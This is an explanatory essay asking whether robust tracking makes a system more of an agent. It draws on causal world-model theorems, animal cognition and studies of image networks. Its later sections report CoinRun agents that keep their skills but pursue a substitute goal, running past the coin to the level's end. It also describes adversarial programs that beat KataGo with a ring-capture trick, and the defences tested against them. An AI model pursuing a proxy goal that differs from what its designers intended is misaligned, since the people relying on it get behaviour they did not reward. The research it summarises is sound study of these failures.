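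"Must have learned" also needs qualifying. The theorem shows that the system's policies contain the same information as a causal model. An observer could use the same method to recover the causal graph from a huge table listing the best rule for each possible change on the ward, although the table does no reasoning about infection or fever. And if a system retrains on fresh data after each change, some of the information may come from that data, so only a system that adapts without retraining must have had all of it beforehand.

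### Agents that can reach many goals

A second theorem concerns agents that face a wide range of goals rather than changes of environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it reliably achieves goals with many steps. For such agents, this rules out the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

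Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term "world model" remains loosely defined. In this theorem it means specifically an approximation of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities stay fixed. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps, each to be completed either next or eventually, or a choice between such sequences. The depth n of a goal is its number of steps. The agent's failure rate δ is 0.1 if it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best possible agent would.

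Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.075 at 101 and 0.0075 at 10,001. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would have to be accurate to within about 0.02 at a depth of 10,001. But for a rare event, such as one that happens once in 1,000 tries, the bound at a depth of 101 is almost five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about it.

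The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time. An observer lets the robot choose between two goals, having the door open at most r times in ten pushes or having it open more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. A good agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so as the observer raises r from 0, the robot switches to "at most r" at r = 7. The observer can then infer that the probability of a push opening the door is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would shrink to between 0.694 and 0.704. The robot needn't touch the door, because the observer only has to see its first action for each r.

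The requirement does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If the very next action has to achieve the goal, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. This also explains the flaw in the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. The theorem counts a policy as a model even if it does the same thing in every state.

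The 2024 theorem applies to a classifier, but the 2025 theorem doesn't, because a classifier gives its answer in one step. An agent can also satisfy the 2025 theorem without being robust. For example, a nursing robot might know how likely each action is to lead to each combination of infection and fever. It can then plan for any goal on its own ward without knowing whether, at a given moment, infection causes fever or the reverse. But it might make the wrong choice when somebody introduces a fever drug. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Sterelny's two steps, from one cue to many and from one response to many, therefore seem to differ in the knowledge they require as well as in their purpose.

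### Objections and extensions

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 theorem shows that the information is in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Looking inside a network gives stronger evidence of use. Richens and Everitt describe a network that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to suit the altered board.

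Another objection is that no real agent meets the theorem's conditions, because any agent will fail completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues tested this in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error when the agents did well on average. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the environment was tiny and randomly generated.

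Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, turns that observation into a theorem. It requires only low average regret, and the agent may act at random. When an agent chooses between two options with chances of success u₁ and u₂, its regret as a share of the best possible result is

δ = w · |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂)

where w is the probability that it picks the worse option. If one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, a regret of 0.05 means that the agent picks the worse one less than 6% of the time. If the chances are 60% and 40%, it may do so 15% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore get most of the easy comparisons right, and enough of these reveal the probabilities.

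Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices, but only with a failure rate below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals for the sticky door will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, even if it knows nothing about how often the door opens. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough to recover the probabilities.

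Both extend the argument to environments that the agent sees only in part. Nayebi finds that in these environments the agent must remember whatever past observations affect the predictions it has to make. But an observer may be unable to recover the environment's hidden workings, because different workings can produce the same observations.

Even when the environment is fully observable, the model recovered from an agent's behaviour has limits. If half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. Nayebi proves that an agent could be perfect at every tested goal without its behaviour revealing which is true.

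### Every shift or a few tests?

The 2024 theorem requires low regret under every local intervention. A yes-or-no variable allows four, since its value can be left alone, set to yes, set to no, or swapped. Two such variables allow 16 combinations and 20 allow about 1.1 trillion, not counting mixtures. The proof uses only some of these, but the tests of image networks described earlier changed just one or two things, usually a background, a texture or an extra object. A network can pass those tests without coming close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

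Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still implies some causal knowledge, though they don't prove it. In Nayebi's results, an agent has to draw only the distinctions that its tasks test, so this knowledge may be limited. For example, a network that does well on birds with swapped backgrounds must have learned something that separates birds from backgrounds, but it needn't have learned how webbed feet relate to water.

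A shortcut can be the better choice when a system has met few environments. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that, below some number of different environments, a system that patches its shortcuts can outperform one that learns the underlying mechanism. It lists finding that number as an open problem. The size of the changes between environments also matters. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) proves, for a simple class of linear causal models, that large shifts separate predictors that remain accurate from those that don't. But its guarantees weaken when the causal graph or the set of shifted variables is unknown.

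### Does adding cues count?

Suppose the doctor now checks for a cough as well as a fever. Among both infected and uninfected patients, a cough is as common as a fever, and the two occur independently within each group. The best rule on the old ward is now to flag anyone with either symptom. The table shows the regret per patient, relative to the best policy for the same cues, if a doctor keeps using the old ward's best rule after a change.

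| Change on the ward | Fever only | Fever or cough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A drug suppresses fever | 0.50 | 0 |
| Drugs suppress fever and cough | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only 2% of patients are infected | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With the second cue, the doctor is perfectly robust to the fever drug without knowing anything about causes. An examiner who tested only that change could not distinguish this doctor from one with a full causal model, but testing the changes in the other rows would reveal the difference. When infection is rare, the doctor does worse with the second cue, because the rule now produces more false alarms.

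The extra cue also does little to reveal the causal graph. The records now rule out some graphs, such as one in which fever and cough are independent causes of infection. But they fit equally well whether infection causes both symptoms or fever causes infection, which then causes the cough. Adding more symptoms of the same kind would leave the same doubt about fever. Other kinds of variables can help, such as several independent causes of infection.

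Richens and Everitt conclude from this that if the training data don't determine the causal structure, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all the changes in their class, however many examples it has. The doctor lacks a record of what happens after an intervention. If the new ward's records showed that 30% of patients were still infected after taking the fever drug, the doctor could rule out fever as the cause without checking any further symptom.

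## What does agency require beyond tracking?

The second symptom made the doctor's rule harder to mislead without adding much to what the doctor knew about causes. There is still an argument that extra cues make a system more of an agent:

1. A system that tracks something by several cues registers facts about the thing itself, and not only the cues that reach its senses.
2. Registering such facts is part of acting for goals.
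3. So the more robustly a system tracks things, the more of an agent it is.

Philosophers call facts about things beyond the body distal. An example is whose egg is in the warbler's nest, as opposed to the pattern of light on the warbler's retina.

The argument has some appeal. A male *Photinus* firefly that flies towards any flash with the right delay seems to be after flashes, even if he evolved to find mates. If he also checked the female's smell and turned back when it was wrong, it would be more natural to say he was after a mate.

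Three cases are useful for testing it. The first is a host bird that, like the American robins, throws out an egg if it looks wrong in at least two of size, colour and spotting. The second is an image classifier that engineers have made less reliant on shortcuts, so it recognises cows on beaches and ducks in woods. The third is the vervet monkey, which responds to a martial eagle in several ways.

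### Do more cues reach the thing itself?

The frog that snapped at a pellet may have been responding to food or only to something small, dark and moving, and the same question arises for a bird that rejects an egg. Adams and Maher open *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* with a passage on the difficulty that one can take any response as a response to several different things.

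Extra cues don't settle whether a host registers that an egg is its own. It might register only that the egg has at least two of three features, which is more complicated than checking a single cue but still concerns only the egg's surface. A parasite's egg with the right size and colour would meet that condition.

A single cue can also carry information about something distal. In an example from Ganson, the smell of a male's pheromones makes a female ovulate. The chemicals cause the response, but it is useful only because a male is more likely to be nearby when they are present. By the same reasoning, the cockroach already registers something about toads, even though it relies on a single cue.

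The philosopher Tyler Burge draws the line between sensation and perception, according to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity*. Sensation can be explained wholly or largely by what stimulates the surface of the body, while perception can be explained only by states that are accurate or inaccurate about the world. Burge thinks that calling a thermostat's state accurate adds nothing to the explanation of what the thermostat does.

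His account relies on perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent the same distal feature while conditions change. Suppose a host bird's eggs reflect 60% of the light that falls on them, and a cuckoo's eggs reflect 30%. In bright light of 100 units, the eggs reflect 60 and 30 units. When a cloud halves the light, they reflect 30 and 15. A bird that senses 30 units could be looking at its own egg under a cloud or at a cuckoo's egg in the sun.

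If the nest lining reflects 20% of the light, the bird can solve the problem by comparing the egg with the lining. Its own egg is always three times as bright as the lining, and the cuckoo's egg one and a half times as bright. A bird that instead checked the egg's size as well as its brightness would also make fewer mistakes, but its measure of brightness would still change with every cloud. Both birds use two inputs, but only the first, which divides one input by the other, has something like constancy for how pale an egg is. Constancy depends on how a system combines its inputs.

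A hardened classifier might have learned to discount lighting and background, or it might have learned a longer list of patches that go with cows. The first premise is therefore true of some robust trackers and not others. If Ganson is right, it is also true of many systems with only one cue.

### Can a system act for goals without perceiving anything?

Burge doesn't think agency requires perception. In *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009) and in the later book, he describes a primitive kind of agency that precedes perception and representation. Behaviour of this kind belongs to the whole organism and comes from what he calls its central behavioural capacities.

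Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, examines whether "central" in Burge's account could refer to a cell's nucleus or a central nervous system. He concludes that the account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. But he agrees that an account of basic agency shouldn't assume representation, because nobody yet knows which organisms have representations. Fermín Fulda likewise argues that agency doesn't presuppose cognition, and defines it as the capacity to respond to what the surroundings offer. He argues that bacteria are too adaptable to count as mere machines, although they don't respond to reasons in the open-ended way that thinking agents do.

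If any of these philosophers is right, the second premise is false as a general claim. It could still be true of the more demanding agency that Sterelny wants to explain, in which beliefs guide action.

Pollon's own account does give extra cues a role. He argues that simple organisms such as the water flea *Daphnia* don't have a separate response for each feature of their surroundings, as Sterelny's detection systems would suggest. Instead, they move towards the best place overall, given several features that matter to them and often conflict. He calls this utopic behaviour. An invented example with three depths of a pond shows how it works:

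| Depth | Food | Danger from fish | Food minus danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A flea that could sense only food would go to the surface, and one that could sense only fish would go to the bottom. A flea that senses both can find the middle. A flea with three ways of sensing fish and none of sensing food would measure the danger more accurately but still go to the bottom. On an account like Pollon's, cues matter when they carry information about different things the organism needs. Robust tracking adds cues for the same thing, as the host does with eggs.

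### More responses or finer perception?

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because more of one necessary part may not produce more of the whole, just as doubling only the flour in a recipe doesn't make twice as much cake.

Sterelny can reply that tracking the world is part of human agency, but that a robust tracker may still have only one response. Browne, in *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, compares robust tracking to demanding better evidence before responding. The three-cue host and the hardened classifier meet this standard. For Sterelny, agency would also require belief-like states, which can inform many actions, and preferences, which set the goals of those actions.

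Papineau agrees that decoupled representation was an important step in evolution, but he doubts that response breadth is the right way to identify it. A vervet that hides from one eagle and watches another might be recognising two different things, an eagle about to strike and an eagle far away, with one fixed response to each. Sterelny acknowledges this possibility in a footnote, but replies that at least the monkey's representation of a martial eagle as such isn't tied to a single response. Papineau accepts the reply but would prefer a kind of decoupling that doesn't disappear when one describes the monkey's perception in more detail.

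He instead asks whether one representation leads to different behaviour when it combines with different motivational states. He defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce some definite effect, such as getting food or warmth. An animal that sees a fruit tree may rest in its shade when it is hot and climb it when it is hungry. The sight of the tree affects what the animal does only in combination with whichever motive is active.

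The animal passes only if the same representation guides both behaviors. If it moves into the shade because it sees the shadow and climbs because it sees fruit, it has two narrow systems, like the frog.

Two kinds of learning help to separate the cases. In stimulus-response learning, an animal associates a stimulus with a behaviour but doesn't register what the behaviour is good for. In response-outcome learning, it also registers the outcome. The table shows what two hypothetical rats would do when a bell rings. One has learned to press a lever for food through stimulus-response learning. The other has learned through response-outcome learning that a lever brings food and a chain brings water.

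| State of the rat | Stimulus-response rat | Response-outcome rat |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Presses the lever | Presses the lever |
| Thirsty | Presses the lever | Pulls the chain |
| Neither | Presses the lever | Does neither |

Only the second rat passes Papineau's test. The first rat could still have response breadth, because stimulus-response learning can attach one behaviour to a distant fruit tree and another to a near one.

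An animal can respond to something in several ways and still fail Papineau's test, because the responses may all serve one purpose. The vervet's hiding, fighting and watching may all be ways to avoid being eaten. To pass, a vervet would also have to use the sight of an eagle for some other purpose, such as grabbing food that a frightened rival had dropped. A reed warbler's mobbing, calling and egg rejection don't pass either, because they all help to keep cuckoos out of its nest. Both species may pass with other things they recognise, such as trees. But giving the warbler another way to recognise a cuckoo's egg would not add a second purpose.

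### How common is decoupling?

Sterelny conjectures that decoupled representation may have appeared only when great apes began to track what other apes know and want. Papineau expects it to be more widespread, and points out that Sterelny's own explanation of some rat experiments requires response-outcome learning.

If Christensen is right that decoupled representation is found throughout multicellular animals, the ancestors of reed warblers had it long before cuckoos laid eggs in their nests, so cues for recognising eggs can't have produced it. Decoupled representation also can't be what distinguishes vervets from warblers.

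Walmsley defends Sterelny but concedes that Sterelny's account explains little about how simple control shades into complex control, and that the boundary between input and output is sometimes unclear. That boundary matters for any argument that separates cues from responses. A bird that turns an egg over to look at the other side is both responding to the egg and gathering a cue. The distinction is still clear enough for the host and the classifier, because each can weigh one more feature without needing a new way to respond to an egg or a picture.

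Other experiments on rats, by the psychologist Tony Dickinson, show how good tracking can be without any decoupling. Suppose a rat gets food in half of the minutes when it presses a lever and in half of the minutes when it doesn't. Pressing doesn't change how often it gets food, and rats stop doing it. Now suppose a brief flash comes before all the food that arrives without a press. In the minutes without a flash, the rat gets food half the time if it presses and never if it doesn't, and rats learn to press.

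These rats distinguish a real dependence from a misleading pattern, which a network that relies on a shortcut fails to do. Yet Sterelny denies that they have a decoupled representation of the dependence, because the experiments show them using what they know only to press levers. Papineau agrees, and suggests that the rat's knowledge may consist entirely in its tendency to press the lever when hungry, in which case it can't guide anything else. On this view, an animal needs an explicit representation of what causes what before it can use the knowledge for other purposes.

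This is the closest animal parallel to a classifier trained not to rely on shortcuts. The animal and the classifier have both learned to ignore a misleading correlation, and each may be able to use what it learned for only one task.

### Drives and preferences

Papineau's test also requires motives, and Sterelny divides these into drives and preferences. A drive such as thirst registers a departure from the body's normal balance and pushes the animal to correct it. A preference represents something to bring about in the outside world, such as a new roof on one's house. Sterelny thinks that preferences evolved late, perhaps only in the human lineage, and that even people don't have them completely. He credits them with several advantages over drives, and Papineau has an objection to each:

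| Supposed advantage of preferences | Objection |
|---|---|
| They don't need an immediate feeling of reward | A patient who had lost his emotional reactions couldn't decide between everyday options |
| They can aim at changes outside the body | The male sex drive already aims at fertilising a female, whatever hormones switch it on |
| Animals can learn new ones | Many birds and mammals come to value a landmark that they regularly pass on the way to food |
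| Several can influence one action | Any animal should be able to eat and watch for predators at once, unless the two require incompatible behaviour |

Papineau concludes that apes differ from other animals in degree, not in kind. Many species can learn to value whatever reliably comes before something they already value, so they can learn to value anything they can recognise. People can represent more kinds of things than other animals can, so they want more kinds of things.

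This is the best support in his paper for the argument being tested, although he doesn't use it that way. If an animal already has motives and can learn new ones, then recognising more things gives it more possible goals. Extra cues could help, because an animal can't learn to want only one of two things if it can't tell them apart by the one cue it uses. But the cues would add agency only through the motives and the learning. The classifier has neither, so an extra cue can't give it a new goal.

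Sterelny thinks drives are usually enough because the parts of an animal's body gain nothing by deceiving one another, so selection should make the signals of its needs reliable. Spurrett replies that signals can be ambiguous without any deception. For example, artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect sugar. Information about temperature comes from several kinds of receptor, and their proportions vary across the body. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. An animal may therefore need robust tracking for its own needs as well as for things in its environment, such as eggs and eagles.

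An animal with accurate information about a need must still decide what to do about it. Suppose a thirsty animal can go to a waterhole or to a patch of melons. The waterhole would relieve its thirst by 6 units, minus 5 for danger and effort. The melons would relieve its thirst by 4 and its hunger by 3, minus 2 for danger and effort. An animal that always chooses whatever best relieves its most urgent drive goes to the waterhole, for a net gain of 1. An animal that can add up the expected returns goes to the melons, for a net gain of 5.

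Spurrett thinks motivation exists to solve this kind of problem. He argues that Sterelny's account of preferences is too demanding because it requires them to represent states of the world and take part in planning. For Spurrett, the core of desire is that an agent wants some things more than others and does what it wants most. This requires a general sensitivity to reward, which lets the agent compare very different actions. Extra cues would make the animal's estimates more accurate, but it would still need something else to compare its options.

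### Accounts that include cells and machines

Some philosophers define agency without starting from belief and desire. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives three conditions. An agent must define itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings. It must be an active source of its interactions with them. And it must regulate this activity by some norm, which means things can go well or badly for it.

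The first condition excludes most machines. A clock counts as one thing because people treat it as one, whereas a living cell maintains its own boundary. The second excludes a tremor caused by Parkinson's disease, because the person trembles without doing anything. A gliding bird can still count as acting, because it steers with small movements even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions to define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself. They think even very simple cell-like systems can qualify. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention being alive, so a machine that really maintained itself might qualify too.

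Dretske's theory is easier for machines to satisfy. As Butlin (2022) describes it in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the theory requires that some internal state of the system correlate with a feature of the environment, and that the system learn to produce a certain output in that state partly because of this correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. So does AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, because training connects the internal pattern that correlates with pandas to the label "panda".

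Butlin takes this as a reason to reject the theory, since AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal. He proposes that the learning must also be sensitive to instrumental value, which an output has when it leads to something good later. This happens in reinforcement learning, where a system receives rewards instead of right answers and its outputs affect what it meets next. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

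R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose one door gives a reward of 1 and leads to a dead end. Another gives no reward but leads to a room where the best action gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. With γ at 0.9, the estimates for the two doors settle at 1 and 9, so the system learns to choose the second.

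A classifier can't learn anything of this sort, because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and training corrects each label separately. Butlin accepts that this makes agency depend on a system's history. If engineers trained a second network with the first one's choices as the correct answers, it would go through the same door without being an agent. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks behaviour alone should determine whether a system is an agent.

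Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, avoids a single test and describes each system by a profile on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is pursuing certain states in many kinds of situation and maintaining them against disturbance. At a higher level, it involves choosing actions by the value of their expected outcomes.
- Autonomy is starting to act without somebody's prompting and, at a higher level, relying on learning instead of built-in knowledge.
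- Efficacy is affecting the world without a person in between.
- Planning begins with the learned sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin describes, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung suggests that it may require beliefs that can combine with different motives, much as in Papineau's test, and the ability to reflect on one's reasons.

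One system can therefore be more of an agent than another in some respects and less of one in others.

### Which accounts count extra cues?

The table applies the main accounts to the three cases.

| What agency requires | Three-cue host | Hardened classifier | Vervet | Do extra cues add agency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-like states and preferences (Sterelny) | Falls short | Falls short | Comes closer | No |
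| One representation that serves several motives | Not shown for eggs | No | Not shown for eagles | No |
| Behaviour by the whole organism | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A self-sustaining organisation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Learned responses to features (Dretske) | For what it has learned | Yes | For what it has learned | No |
| Learning from later results | For what it has learned this way | No | For what it has learned this way | No |
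| Five dimensions | Some agency | Little or none | Some agency, perhaps more | Perhaps, on one dimension |

The second row gives a condition for belief-like states, not a full account of agency, but Papineau treats meeting that condition as a crucial step towards minds like ours.

On both accounts that require learning, an animal can be an agent even if a particular response is not one of its actions. A host bird probably learns from results when it looks for food, so it is an agent. But rejecting an egg may not be one of its actions, even if it learns what its own eggs look like, because it may never find out whether throwing one out did any good. Hiding from an eagle may not be one of a vervet's actions either. A vervet that fails to hide may die before it can learn from the mistake, so natural selection may have supplied most of the response. It seems odd that hiding should count as an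 action only if the monkey learned to do it, and this is some reason to doubt that learning is essential.

The self-sustaining account has a different difficulty with egg rejection. A warbler that throws out a cuckoo's egg protects its brood but may not help maintain its own body, whereas a vervet keeps itself alive by hiding. On a strict reading of the account, the warbler is an agent, but its egg rejection is a poor example of its agency, regardless of how many cues it uses.

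Adversarial training doesn't give the classifier what Butlin requires. The altered pictures depend on how the network currently answers, so its behaviour does affect its next input. But the training only corrects the network's answer to each altered picture. It never reinforces an answer for making the next picture easier, so the network can't learn to answer for that purpose.

Dretske's theory is the only one of these under which the classifier is clearly an agent, and it counts as one even before anyone trains it to use more cues. A network that recognises waterbirds by the water already has an internal state that correlates with waterbirds in training, and it learned to give its answer because of that correlation. Further cues make the state a more reliable indicator of waterbirds, but the theory includes no claim that greater reliability makes the network more of an agent.

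Dung's first dimension is the exception, because it depends on how well a system keeps reaching the same state as conditions vary. Dung follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a goal, in the minimal sense, when attributing the goal helps people to predict, understand or control what it does. In the earlier invented example, where the mimic had copied one cue, a prediction that a host would get rid of the mimic's eggs would be right 10% of the time for a host that relied on that cue alone, and 83% of the time for one with the two-out-of-three rule. Attributing the goal of having only its own eggs in the nest therefore predicts the second host's behaviour better, so by this standard its extra cues make it somewhat more goal-directed.

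It isn't clear whether the same is true of the classifier. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because there is no state it keeps seeking out. But he also says the best way to predict a large language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. If that is enough for having a goal, a classifier might have the goal of labelling pictures correctly, and hardening it would make the attribution more useful.

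One can object that how well a system succeeds is different from how far it is aiming at anything. A poor archer aims at the target as much as a good one does, although an observer who sees only where the arrows land will find the good archer's goal easier to guess. This distinction is hard to draw using the minimal sense of "goal", because that sense relies on patterns of behaviour. But Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as only one dimension of agency, and extra cues don't change the classifier's position on the others. It still runs only when somebody gives it a picture, and it affects the world only if somebody acts on the label.

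## Do robustness and agency come apart in existing AI systems?

Engineers have built image networks much like the invented hardened classifier. *DINOv3* (2025) describes one that learned from pictures without labels. To test it, the researchers froze the network and trained a single added layer to name the ImageNet classes. They then gave this classifier pictures from collections that differ systematically from ImageNet. It beat the previous version, DINOv2, by 10 percentage points on artistic renderings of objects, by 6 on sketches and by 13 on household objects in unusual positions and surroundings. It also performed best on images with corruptions such as blur and noise.

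DINOv2 was a large improvement on the original DINO. *DINOv2* (2023) reports the figures below for classifiers built the same way on each network. The hard photographs are those that an older network misclassified.

| Network | Hard photographs | Artistic renderings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 23.9% | 37.0% | 25.5% |
| DINOv2, small | 33.5% | 53.7% | 41.2% |
| DINOv2, medium | 55.1% | 63.3% | 50.6% |
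| DINOv2, large | 71.3% | 74.4% | 59.3% |

The original DINO is about the size of the medium DINOv2, so most of the gap between them must come from differences in training. Even the large DINOv2 still gets more than a quarter of the hard photographs wrong, and none of these collections includes pictures altered to fool the network being tested. *GramLoop* (2026) also warns that realistic disturbances still impair large networks that outline objects in pictures, but the study it cites for this is from 2024, before DINOv3.

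Like the invented classifier, these systems have no motives, don't maintain themselves and don't learn from later results, however robust they have become. They would count as agents only under Dretske's theory, under which the classifier built on the original DINO would be an agent too.

DINOv2 can do more than label images, because engineers can attach other outputs to the same frozen network, for instance to outline objects or estimate depth. *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* (2023) used several such networks, including a small DINOv2, to provide vision for simulated robot arms. The network's internal states can therefore guide many outputs without being tied to any of them, which is close to Sterelny's description of a decoupled representation. However, an engineer chooses what each state is used for, whereas in Papineau's test the animal's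 own motives determine this. The frozen network also recognises sketches equally well whether it is used to steer an arm or label pictures, so any agency the robot has must come from its other parts.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

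In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, but they generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

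An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the randomly placed coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers think the difference may come entirely from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava, because it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

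Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate rose near the end of a level, with no discernible difference between images with and without a visible coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest estimate when the agent was touching the wall, yet the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

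In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Like the blue tits in the experiments on imperfect mimicry, it relied on colour and neglected shape.

The same paper includes a way to measure whether behaviour is goal-directed, which asks whether an agent or a "device", a policy that isn't aimed at anything, would be more likely to take a given path τ. The two probabilities are

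p_agent(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R),  summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d),  summed over possible devices d

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is p_agent / (p_agent + p_device). Langosco and colleagues calculated this for a small grid with a goal square. All three policies in the table could reach the goal under the original conditions.

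| Behaviour when the grid changes | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the square where the goal used to be | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when its starting point moves | 0.0674 |

The policy that goes to the wrong square counts as an agent just as clearly as the robust one, because the first sum includes every possible goal. For that policy's path, the agent explanation is about eight million times as likely as the device explanation.

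The third row shows that agency requires some robustness. If a policy can't get anywhere once its starting point moves, an observer has little reason to attribute a goal to it. But a system can reach places robustly and still rely on a single misleading cue to choose which place to reach.

This also limits the one way in which extra cues seemed to add agency in the previous section. They made it more useful to attribute a particular goal, such as having only one's own eggs in the nest. The CoinRun agent's behaviour is easier to predict if we attribute to it the goal of reaching the right-hand end rather than getting the coin. The agent tracks the coin poorly, but it is no less goal-directed in this minimal sense.

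The grid is much simpler than CoinRun, where the researchers say such calculations quickly become impractical. The CoinRun agent is also only a modest sort of agent. It meets Butlin's condition because its training rewarded actions for what they led to later, but it can't pass Papineau's test because it has only one motive.

### Repairing the goal

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go to it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with them spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level.

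In other games, the problem is harder to fix. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents on three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute conflicted. In one game, agents learned the intended goal through ordinary training once this share was about 1%. In the other two, it took about 10%.

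They also explain why rare conflicts may not be enough. If the best possible reward is 1 and the goals conflict in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores the intended goal in all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce such an agent. They instead had a second program choose levels in which the agent did much worse than it could have. This is similar to group DRO, which gave more weight to the pictures an image network got wrong. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, every version of this method worked when the goals conflicted in only 1% of levels. But in a game about collecting keys to open chests, the most flexible version did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate from experience how far the agent fell short.

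Repairing the agent changes what it pursues, so it tracks the coin or the cheese better. It could already navigate, avoid obstacles and learn from later rewards before the repair.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, players place stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Even without searching, it plays like one of the top 100 European professionals, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*.

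The site describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, that won all 1,000 of its games against this version. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to protect. The adversary loses to human amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that it can beat KataGo even when KataGo uses ten million visits per move, and that one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

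*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already been adding positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

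| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Trick with two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
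| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

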